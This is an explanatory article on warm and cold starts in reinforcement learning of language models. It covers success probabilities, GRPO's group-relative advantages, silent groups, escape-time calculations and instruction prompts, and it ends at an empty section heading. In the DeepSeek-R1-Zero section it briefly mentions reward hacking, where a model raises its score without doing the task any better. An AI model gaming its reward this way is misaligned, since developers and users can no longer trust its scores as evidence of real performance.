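# Warm and cold starts in reinforcement learning of language models: when a prompt supplies enough reward to learn from

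## What a reinforcement learning run starts from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers use it to improve large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The model does not need to be shown how to solve a problem, but it must sometimes solve one, because the training can only strengthen successes that occur. A run that begins with some successes has a warm start, and a run that begins with almost none has a cold start. The kind of start depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and, less obviously, the text around each question.

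### Base models, prompts and templates

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well. The result is called a base model, and it only continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with another question if the text looks like a page from a school workbook.

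Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often base models try to answer a question instead of just continuing its text. They gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had a second language model sort the responses into attempts to answer, good or bad, and continuations of the question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and the researchers concluded that it is close to a pure base model.

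Most people have only used instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to respond to a request instead of continuing its text. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects inputs with good responses, written by people or by another model, and trains the base model to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. This is expensive because every input needs a finished response to imitate. Reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the responses the model generates.

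The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, which in a training run is usually more than the question. An instruction prompt is text before the question that describes the task, how to reason and how to write the answer. A template is the fixed text into which the training program inserts each question. It may contain special tokens, such as one that marks the start of the user's turn. Many templates include a sentence or two of instructions, so the two overlap.

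### One question through the loop

A training question might be "A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?", with 84 as the reference answer. The training program puts the question into the template and passes it to the model, which writes several complete responses, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A checker gives each rollout a verifiable reward, which is a score computed by a rule. Here the score is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, an update slightly changes the parameters to make the rollouts with reward 1 more likely and those with reward 0 less likely. The program then repeats these steps with the next questions, often for thousands of updates. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for reasoning models, describes one iteration the same way and adds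 that developers sometimes include a separate reward for correct formatting.

In this loop, a program scores each rollout. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, contrasts this with preference tuning, where the scores come from a trained model that estimates what people like. A program takes little compute to run, and an answer is unlikely to score higher just for sounding agreeable. But the program applies its criteria literally and returns only a number, so a rollout that went wrong in its last line gets the same 0 as one that was nonsense throughout.

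Suppose the checker gives a strict reward, which requires the text after "Answer:" on the last line to match the expected string exactly. A lenient reward would accept a correct answer regardless of the text around it. A model might plausibly write the four rollouts below, two after the bare question and two after the question with the instruction "Reason step by step, then finish with a line that says Answer: and the number."

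| Input | Possible rollout | Strict reward | Lenient reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | How many pencils are in 9 boxes? How many are in 15 boxes? | 0 | 0 |
| Bare question | There are 84 pencils in 7 boxes. | 0 | 1 |
| With instruction | 7 × 12 = 74. Answer: 74 | 0 | 0 |
| With instruction | 7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 2 = 14, which makes 84. Answer: 84 | 1 | 1 |

The second rollout gets the arithmetic right, but under the strict reward it earns exactly as much as the workbook page above it. Because nothing in the input mentions "Answer:", a run on bare questions could look hopeless even though the model multiplies well. The model might still write the word by chance now and then, since many exam papers use it, and training could build on those rollouts if they were frequent enough.

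The instruction shifts the model's output towards responses the checker can credit, though it contains no arithmetic. It may also help the model get the sum right by prompting it to write out intermediate steps, but the total reward doesn't distinguish the two effects. Verma's troubleshooting guide reflects this distinction. For a run stuck at zero reward, the first things to check include the format reward and the extractor, which is the code that pulls the answer out of the response. The guide covers tasks that are too hard under a different symptom, a success rate that is above zero but won't rise.

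### How often the model succeeds at the outset

The success probability, p, is the chance that one rollout on a given question earns the reward. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on how training can lose rare correct solutions, formally defines p as the probability that a complete response sampled from the model is in the set of correct responses to the prompt. The value before the first update, p0, depends on the model, the prompt and the checker. In the pencil example, a new instruction or a more forgiving checker would raise p0 without changing the model, so a low p0 isn't by itself evidence that a model lacks the skill.

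Nobody can read p off a model directly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single question and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is simply p. With p = 0.3, eight samples contain at least one success 94% of the time. With p = 0.001 the figure is 0.8%, and it takes about 700 samples to have an even chance of seeing a single success.

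Published scores are nearly always averages over many questions, which can hide how a model's successes are distributed. Two models can each have a pass@1 of 10% on the same ten questions. If the first solves one question every time and the other nine never, its pass@8 is also 10%. If the second solves each question on one attempt in ten, its pass@8 is 57%. The second is a much better candidate for reinforcement learning because repeated attempts will soon produce a success on every question. The first can't improve on the question it always solves, and it has no successes to reinforce on the other nine.

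A warm start is a training run whose model already earns reward on a usable share of its first attempts. A cold start is a run whose model earns reward so rarely at first that sampling almost never shows a success. There is no sharp line between the two, and the distinction depends partly on how many rollouts the budget allows. At a p0 of 0.001, eight rollouts on a question will usually show no success, while ten thousand will show about ten.

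Both definitions are about reward, but they are easy to mistake for definitions about prompts because the two can change together. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) describes an experiment where they did. It set up a warm-start and a cold-start scenario for a small Qwen model, using questions about financial reports and questions that require combining several facts. The warm-start inputs were ordinary prompts that described the task and explained how to format the answer, and the untrained model was sometimes right. The cold-start inputs did neither, so the model had to discover both how to solve the problem and how to write down the answer.

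Whether a run starts warm depends on the model as well as the prompt. A model that can't do the task will earn no reward even with the most careful instructions, while one that readily answers bare questions can have a warm start without any. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses "cold-start regimes" for settings where the base model initially fails, without referring to how the question is phrased.

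### Two meanings of "cold start"

Research papers also use "cold start" to mean nearly the opposite, the supervised fine-tuning meant to prevent one. The confusion goes back at least to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the reasoning model of that name in January 2025. Before the reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned their base model on thousands of long worked solutions to prevent what they describe as an "early unstable cold start phase". They called these solutions "cold-start data", and elsewhere in the paper they refer to supervised fine-tuning itself "as a cold start".

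Some later papers use "cold start" for reinforcement learning that follows training on demonstrations, while others call the same procedure a warm start. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a brief round of fine-tuning "as a cold start", only to make the responses follow a fixed format. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) contrasts "cold-start RL", which follows a short supervised stage, with "pure RL", which has no such stage. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) and a study of hateful memes, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), use "cold-start" only for reinforcement learning straight from the base model. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) calls a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning "warm-started".

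"Supervised warm-up" is a less misleading name for the stage. The bigger problem is that all of these usages describe what the developer did before reinforcement learning, not how much reward the model could earn when it began. A run can skip the warm-up and still have plenty of reward from the first step, as the most famous run of this kind did.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Alongside R1, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without demonstrations. Developers usually did supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's own earlier work had relied heavily on supervised data. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and added only a prompt template and a rule-based reward.

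The template was a short paragraph describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks and then answers, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The developers specified only this format and did not ask the model to reflect on its work or use any particular strategy, because they wanted to see what would develop without such hints.

The reward had two parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer, or a compiler helped test a program against prepared cases. For format, a second rule checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. The developers did not use a neural network as the judge because they had found that large-scale training with one can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task any better. Training used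 Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of several rollouts on the same question.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for secondary-school students, the model's pass@1, averaged over 16 responses per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer among many samples raised its accuracy to 86.7%. The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back and correct earlier steps in some of them. The responses were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, which is one reason the developers gave R1 itself demonstrations. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun estimated that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning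 in language models might owe something to R1.

The most important number for the starting point is 15.6%, the share of attempts at hard competition problems that were already correct before training. R1-Zero is clearly a cold start in the vocabulary of *Structure Over Scale*, since it had no supervised warm-up, but it looks warm when measured by reward. The 15.6% is an average over exam problems rather than the training questions, so it is only a rough guide to p0 in the actual run, but it is well above zero.

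In the supplement to the journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek attributes those early successes to pretraining. The base model had trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked lines of reasoning, so it could produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In March 2025, some months before the journal version appeared, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero's template and no reinforcement learning. They found that it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" and proposed to check its own work, behaviour that many readers had taken as the striking product of reinforcement learning.

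The result that made reinforcement learning without demonstrations famous also left unclear how much of the success came from training and how much from the base model and its template. Liu and colleagues proposed choosing the template that suits the model and measuring pass@8 before any training. If the model can't produce even one correct response, they argued, reinforcement learning can't improve it, because there is no reward signal. Every base model they tested passed. Eight failures on a question don't prove that p is zero, since a model with p = 0.01 would fail all eight 92% of the time. But a training run that draws eight rollouts for that question has the same 92% chance of getting no correct response.

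## How correct answers become a training signal

GRPO compares the model's attempts at the same question. Each rollout gets a number, called its advantage, for how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts,

advantage_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where r_i is the rollout's reward, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the G rewards. The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their average, so it is zero when they are all equal. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

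### One group of eight

Suppose the model tries the pencil question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages always sum to zero.

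For each rollout, the training program then finds the direction of parameter change that would make that exact response more likely. It multiplies each direction by the rollout's advantage, averages the eight results and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a correct response contains two mistakes that are corrected before it reaches 84, the update makes those mistakes more likely too.

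The size of the whole update has a simple formula, which comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of the G rollouts are correct,

update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average direction of the correct rollouts − average direction of the wrong ones)

The multiplier is just the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight it is 0.50 for four successes, 0.43 for two, 0.33 for one and 0 for none. One success is worth two thirds as much as four, and the largest single drop is the step from one success to none. (The formula leaves aside two common additions to GRPO, a cap on large changes and a penalty for drifting away from the original model.)

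The division by the standard deviation is controversial. Without it, the multiplier would be 0.11 for a question with one success in eight and 0.25 for a question with four, so the first would count less than half as much as the second, instead of two thirds as much. Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. The extra weight is useful for a run that starts with few successes, but it can also reinforce bad reasoning. A single success among 32 rollouts has an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, which *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes as a disproportionately high weight for one rollout. Because the checker only looks at the final answer, if that success was a lucky guess after bad reasoning, the model gets a strong push towards that reasoning.

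### Groups with nothing to compare

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the numerator is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) work through this case with the constant included in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Every advantage is exactly zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. Bay and Yearick call both kinds of group silent.

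Eight failures teach the model nothing under GRPO because it measures each reward against the group's own average, and when all eight fail, that average equals every reward. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed reference instead, giving every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one an advantage of −1. A group of failures then pushes the model away from all the responses it just tried.

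They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with only four rollouts per question. The model scored 25.5% before training. After 200 steps, it scored 28.4% when trained with the group average and 73.8% when trained with the fixed reference, each averaged over seven runs. With eight rollouts per question, the two methods reached 81.7% and 85.8%. Doubling the group size closed most of the gap, as one would expect if silent groups were the main problem. But the starting score is strangely low for a model of this size on such easy problems, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish with an answer the checker could read.

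### How often a group is mixed

Suppose each rollout on a question is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Anything else is a mixed group, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The table applies this to groups of 32 rollouts and batches of 64 questions, the sizes Lin and Ie used for their small Qwen model. For simplicity, all 64 questions have the same p.

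| p | Chance that a group is mixed | Mixed groups per batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 62 |
| 0.01 | 27.5% | 18 |
| 0.001 | 3.2% | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 10^-8 | about 1 in 3 million | 0.00002 |

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can still learn something from every batch. At a success rate of 0.0001, a group with both correct and incorrect answers appears about once in five batches, so learning is slow but possible. At 10^-8, such a group appears on average once in about 49,000 batches, far more than the 192 to 312 batches in Lin and Ie's runs.

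The last row describes a real case. When Lin and Ie gave the small Qwen model bare questions, they estimated p at 10^-8 or less for every question in the first batch. That is too small to measure by counting successes, so they had the model write 32 chains of reasoning for each question, calculated its probability of giving the exact reference answer after each one, and averaged the results.

The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so a question the model gets right 99.99% of the time is as useless for GRPO as one it gets right 0.01% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to decide which questions to train on at full strength. With eight rollouts per question, at least 83.2% of groups are mixed when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, but only 57% are at p = 0.1.

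Real question sets mix easy and hard questions, which makes silent groups more common than the average p suggests. The model in the previous section, which always solves one question in ten and never solves the other nine, has an average p of 10% but never produces a mixed group. Nie and colleagues prove that, for a given average, uneven difficulty can only increase the share of silent groups. Their runs used four rollouts per question and had an average success rate of about 25%, so 32% of groups would have been silent if all questions were equally hard. In the log of one run, 69% of 800 groups were silent, most of them all-fail. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded success rates that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems.

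*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that across training checkpoints, the share of all-fail problems correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that solves more problems will leave fewer entirely unsolved, whatever the cause of its improvement.

DAPO, a popular remedy, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples more questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. This requires sampling between three and four groups for each usable one at p = 0.01, and would require three million at p = 10^-8. Larger groups help in the same limited way. Bay and Yearick calculate that for a question's average update to come within 5% of that of an unlimited group, it needs 11 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05.

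### What a string of failures shows

Like eight failures, 32 in a row don't prove that p is zero. A model with p = 0.089 would fail all 32 attempts 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 32 failures therefore rule out a p above about 9%, but no lower value. More generally, after K failures in a row, p is probably below approximately 3/K.

Cai and colleagues sampled each of their training problems up to 256 times and put the unsolved ones in a category called "Beyond". By the same calculation, 256 failures only show that p is probably below 1.2%. If p = 0.005, the model would fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time, yet about 15% of groups of 32 would be mixed. Cai and colleagues define the category by the sampling budget and rightly call their boundary an empirical proxy.

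Very small samples can mislead, even in research on this exact problem. Nie and colleagues report that at the start of training, 57.5% of questions had a p of zero, 22.5% had a p of one, and 90% of groups of two would be silent. These figures would be consistent with estimating each question's p from just two rollouts, with one success and one failure on each of the other 20% of questions. If so, only 80% of the observed pairs were silent, and the extra ten points come from treating two failures as proof that p is zero and two successes as proof that it is one. Both 80% and 90% are well above the 56% that the average p predicts.

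Pooling the questions gives a tighter limit. If all 2,048 rollouts in a batch of 64 questions fail, the average p across those questions is probably below 0.15%. This still doesn't settle whether the run is worth continuing, because the average p could be 0.001, in which case the next batch will probably contain a success, or 10^-8, in which case the run will almost certainly end without one.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a group of rollouts practically never solves, and distinguishes a p of exactly zero, where no amount of sampling helps, from a p that is merely tiny. A p of exactly zero is unusual for a language model because the model gives every possible next token some probability, so any correct response that fits within the length limit could appear. The main exception is a training program that discards unlikely tokens before sampling, which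 can make a correct response impossible.

### Why unlimited sampling would not be enough

The calculated update was exactly zero because the group happened to contain no success, even though the question's p was above zero. More rollouts would eventually fix this sampling problem, but a second problem would remain even if the training program could take infinitely many samples and follow the exact gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest.

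With a 0/1 reward, the average reward on a question is simply p. By the chain rule of calculus,

gradient of p = p × (gradient of log p)

Statisticians call the gradient of log p the score (unrelated to the checker's score), written s here. The gradient of p is p times s, so at p = 10^-8 it still points the right way but is a hundred million times shorter than s. Sampling gives the same result on average. If s has an ordinary length, one rollout in a hundred million contributes an update of ordinary size, and the others contribute nothing useful.

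Nie and colleagues' fixed reference doesn't avoid this problem. It makes the update from an all-fail group nonzero, but they prove that its average is proportional to the gradient of p. When p is tiny, the update mostly moves the model from one wrong answer to another.

Lin and Ie ran an experiment that separates the two problems. On bare questions, they replaced the yes-or-no reward with the probability that the model would give the reference answer after each line of reasoning it had sampled. That probability may be tiny but is never exactly zero, so no question is silent. A small Qwen model, a larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma model still scored 0 on all three benchmarks. When Lin and Ie also amplified the updates on questions with a low p strongly enough, all three models learned the tasks. Silent groups therefore can't fully explain a failed cold start.

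### How long p takes to grow

How much a tiny gradient matters depends on how p changes over a whole run. Lin and Ie analyse this change using gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient instead of in separate steps.

Suppose the objective is the expected reward, p. The parameters move at a velocity equal to the gradient of p, which is p × s. The resulting growth of p is the gradient of p multiplied by that velocity, which gives

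growth rate of p = p² × |s|²

where |s| is the length of the score. Now suppose the objective is the log-likelihood, log p. The parameters move at a velocity equal to s itself, so

growth rate of p = p × |s|²

Supervised fine-tuning is a familiar example of the second kind because it raises the log-probability of a demonstration. For a single question, both objectives change the model in the same direction and differ only in how fast they change it.

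With |s| fixed at 1, going from p0 to a target of 0.5 takes time 1/p0 − 2 for expected reward and ln(0.5/p0) for log-likelihood.

| p0 | Time with expected reward | Time with log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 998 | 6.2 |
| 10^-8 | about 100,000,000 | 18 |

The time units are arbitrary because they depend on the learning rate and the length of the score, so only the comparisons are meaningful. From a warm start at 0.1, training on expected reward takes five times as long as training on log-likelihood, which is acceptable because it needs no demonstrations. From 10^-8, it takes more than five million times as long. In general, the time grows like 1/p0 for expected reward and like log(1/p0) for log-likelihood.

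The growth is also very uneven. With expected reward, raising p from 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-8 takes half of the hundred million units, though the change is too small to notice. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 8 units. A graph of the reward would look flat for nearly the entire run and then rise sharply, so a flat curve can't show whether a run is stuck or still at an early stage.

GRPO does somewhat better than plain expected reward because it divides by the standard deviation. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that within mixed groups, GRPO's average update is the ideal gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on p. When successes are very rare, almost every mixed group contains exactly one success, whose advantage is √(G − 1). For groups of 32, this makes the average update about 5.6 times larger and shortens the wait from p = 10^-8 from 100 million units to about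 18 million, which is still far too long.

Some of Lin and Ie's runs on prompted questions show a similar pattern on an observable scale. They trained the small Qwen model with a strict reward on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. At a fifth of the usual learning rate, 260 of the 282 batches contained no success, and the overall rate was roughly one success in 25,000 rollouts. Accuracy, measured leniently on the most common of 16 answers, rose only from 22.2% to 22.9%. Three runs at the usual learning rate also began slowly, with validation accuracy rising from 28.5% to between 29.2% and 32.0% after 50 batches. By batch 100 it had reached between 44.3% and 51.3%.

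### What the escape times assume

The calculation follows one question in continuous time, with exact gradients. Lin and Ie prove that expected reward takes time of at least order 1/p0 to reach 0.5, assuming that the score never exceeds some fixed length. If the score also never becomes too short, the time is at most of that order. They stop at 0.5 because the score shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

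Treating the score's length as constant is a simplification, but it doesn't matter much. In the simplest model with one adjustable parameter, the score has length 1 − p and the times have exact formulas. Starting from p = 0.1, the times are 13.3 for expected reward and 3.1 for log-likelihood, compared with 8 and 1.6 when the length is constant. Starting from p = 10^-8, they are still about a hundred million and 19.

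Real training uses many questions at once, and learning to solve one may help with another, but Lin and Ie show that this can't beat the speed limit by much. No question can reach the target sooner than the limit for the question that started with the highest p. Taking separate steps on small batches, as real training does, can at most halve this minimum time if the steps are small enough. If every question starts near 10^-8, training on them together can't avoid a long wait. If a few start at 0.1, the minimum wait is short, and success on those may spread to the rest. This is the hope behind training on easier problems first, though the proof doesn't show that it will happen. Questions can also interfere with each other, which makes training slower than the calculation for a single question suggests.

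### The base model barrier

The escape times apply to training that follows a gradient, so a better algorithm might avoid them. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a limit for any algorithm that learns only from whether complete responses are correct. They count reward queries, each of which submits one response to the checker.

Their model is much simpler than a real language model. It generates a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and training adjusts only its last layer. Each question has exactly one correct response. They also assume that some setting of the last layer scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ whenever the response so far is correct. This means a good solution exists, so the only difficulty is finding it.

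For questions where the untrained model already gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a version of policy gradient (the family of methods that includes GRPO) can reduce the error to ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. If α is 0.01, this number of queries is quite practical.

The barrier concerns the average error over all questions and depends on a quantity called the likelihood quantile. If the questions are ranked by the probability that the untrained model gives to the correct response, the likelihood quantile for a target error of 5% is the value one twentieth of the way up from the bottom. The number of queries needed is roughly one divided by the product of this value and γ².

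Suppose the untrained model succeeds with probability 0.05 on 90% of the questions and 10^-8 on the other 10%. To reach 20% error, it doesn't need to solve any of the hard questions, so the likelihood quantile is 0.05 and the amount of training required is proportional to 1/0.05, or 20. To reach 5% error, it has to solve at least half of the hard questions, so the quantile falls to 10^-8 and the amount of training required is proportional to a hundred million.

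The odds of a correct response can be much lower than that. A model that picks tokens at random finds the correct response with probability 1/k^N, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the response length. For a vocabulary of 32 and a length of 128, that is around 10^-193. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that there are tasks where a base model is no better than random on the questions it hasn't mastered. On such tasks, no pretraining method does better unless it has enough labelled examples for ordinary pretraining to reach about the target error by itself. Training on outcome rewards then adds little, unless it makes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the response.

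A small experiment with these dimensions used 32 groups of similar inputs. On four of them, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^-12. After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 samples each, the probability on all four was still near zero, while inputs that started with a higher probability had improved. When the checker instead reported after each token whether the response was still correct, the average probability on those four rose. Checking every token replaces one search among k^N responses with N searches among k tokens, at most a few thousand possibilities here. This requires a perfect checker for unfinished responses, which few real tasks have.

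They also compared the base and trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 500 competition problems and found some that neither version solved. This is weak support for the theorem, because they sampled each problem 64 times, and 64 failures are compatible with a p of more than 4%.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that some tasks are this hard for any algorithm, but does not establish whether ordinary mathematics problems are among them. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, and real training changes all of a model's layers, so progress on one problem may carry over to others in ways the simple model excludes. The limit also does not apply to methods that train on the correct answer, which contains far more information than a yes or a no. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore work from a cold start where outcome rewards fail.

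In the theorem, the base model matters only through the probabilities it gives to correct responses, and those depend on the whole input. If a new instruction raised the probability of a correct response to the hard questions in the example from 10^-8 to 0.01, reaching a 5% error would take a millionth of the work, without any change to the model.

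## The same model trained with and without instructions

Instructions can greatly raise a model's success rate without further training. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) started the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the words "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

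Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith and found that the wording mattered. "First," scored 77.3%, almost as well as the original sentence, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and a remark about a good restaurant nearby scored 17.5%, about the same as no opening. Extra text alone didn't help, so the gain came from getting the model to reason before it answered.

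Their experiment also shows how easily a gain in reasoning can be confused with a gain in readability. After the model wrote its reasoning, the program added a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and read the answer from what followed. The runs without the reasoning sentence also had an answer cue. On MultiArith, changing that cue to "The answer is" raised the score without reasoning only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the jump to 78.7% with the reasoning sentence was mostly due to reasoning.

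On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, however, reasoning added almost nothing once the model gave readable answers. With the original cue, the reasoning sentence raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but changing the cue raised it to 54.3% without that sentence. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a model that scores 12.7% is probably failing to give a readable yes or no.

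Either effect can decide whether a model learns anything in a reinforcement learning run. Lin and Ie trained a model on the same questions with and without instructions, which shows how much the instructions affect GRPO.

### The two inputs

Lin and Ie used Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, for most of their runs. Alibaba had already trained it to respond to requests, so it isn't a base model. It also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Lin and Ie kept the chat wrapper and the thinking mode in both conditions. The inputs for FinQA, the set of questions about financial reports, compare as follows.

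| Part of the input | With instructions | Bare question |
|---|---|---|
| System message | "You are a helpful assistant." | The same |
| Chat wrapper and thinking mode | On | On |
| Description of the task | A table and text from a financial document, followed by a question | None |
| How to reason | Step by step, briefly, between the thinking markers | None |
| How to answer | One number between answer tags, immediately after the reasoning | None |
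| The example itself | Report text, table and question | The same |

The instructions for the other two question sets are similar but leave out the request for brief reasoning and the guidance on how short the answer should be.

The bare question still comes in a wrapper that presents it as a message from a user, and the model has learned to answer such messages, whereas a base model might continue the pencil question like a workbook page. The model also had room to answer however long it reasoned, because when the reasoning reached a length limit, the training program inserted the marker that ends it and left 128 tokens for the answer.

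In an earlier version of their paper, Lin and Ie warned that the two conditions also differed in input format and required output format. They print the inputs in the latest version, where the example has the same format in both conditions and the instruction is the only difference.

### The questions and the two rewards

*FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests arithmetic on the earnings reports of large American companies. The researchers hired eleven finance professionals to write its 8,281 questions. One question is how the number of vested shares at Garmin, the navigation company, changed from 2005 to 2006. The report's text gives the total value of the shares for each year, and its table gives a value per option. The solver has to divide 9,413 by 20.01 and 8,249 by 9.48, then subtract the second result from the first, which gives about −400.

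About 59% of the questions take a single calculation, and only 14% need both the text and the table. The hard part is often knowing which numbers to use. Two outside finance professionals averaged 91% on a sample, while crowd workers without financial training got 51%.

HotPotQA and MuSiQue test whether a reader can combine facts from different paragraphs. A HotPotQA question might ask where a film's director was born, which requires finding the director and then the birthplace. As *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) describes the two datasets, each HotPotQA question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, only two of them relevant. A MuSiQue question takes two to four steps and comes with twenty paragraphs, and the irrelevant ones are harder to rule out because they come from related questions.

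*MuSiQue* (2021) reports that earlier research had shown models could largely solve HotPotQA without combining facts. Partly for this reason, the MuSiQue dataset builds its questions by chaining simpler ones together. As expected, the small Qwen model does better on HotPotQA than on MuSiQue.

Lin and Ie used only questions with inputs below a certain length. This left 6,145 training questions for FinQA, 9,067 for HotPotQA and 9,985 for MuSiQue, and between 343 and 1,132 test questions per set. Each run went through its training questions twice, with 32 rollouts per question for the small model.

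Lin and Ie trained with a strict and a lenient reward. For the strict reward, the expected string after the reasoning is a line break, the opening answer tag, the reference answer and the closing tag, with nothing else. For the Garmin question, −400, −399.7 and −399.73 are all reasonable answers, but at most one of them can be the reference answer. Lin and Ie scored every test result leniently, including those of models trained with the strict reward.

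### What GRPO learned from each input

The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct on the test questions.

| Qwen 3 0.6B | FinQA | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare questions, after GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With instructions, before training | 9.8 | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| With instructions, after GRPO with the strict reward | 17.6 | 48.5 | 19.8 |
| With instructions, after GRPO with the lenient reward | 30.1 | 53.2 | 28.9 |

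GRPO made no progress on bare questions, where the estimated p began at 10^-8 or less. With instructions, the model could already answer some questions, and training improved its accuracy on all three sets. With the lenient reward, accuracy roughly tripled on FinQA and HotPotQA and quadrupled on MuSiQue.

Before training, the model's accuracy varied widely between questions. If it had its average 18.3% chance of success on every HotPotQA question, at least one of 16 attempts would be correct for 96% of questions. The actual figure was 46.4%. On FinQA it was 28.9% instead of 81%, and on MuSiQue 24.3% instead of 70%. So for most questions, all 16 attempts failed, even with lenient scoring and full instructions. The run was warm because a large minority of questions produced successes.

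Besides making those successes more reliable, training must have enabled the model to solve some questions that the untrained model missed in all 16 attempts. With the lenient reward, the trained model answered more questions correctly in a single attempt than the untrained model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. The rates were 30.1% against 28.9% on FinQA, 53.2% against 46.4% on HotPotQA, and 28.9% against 24.3% on MuSiQue. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, since an answer the program can't read counts as a miss. The untrained model may also have a chance of several percent of solving a question it missed 16 times.

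### A warm start under one reward and a cold one under another

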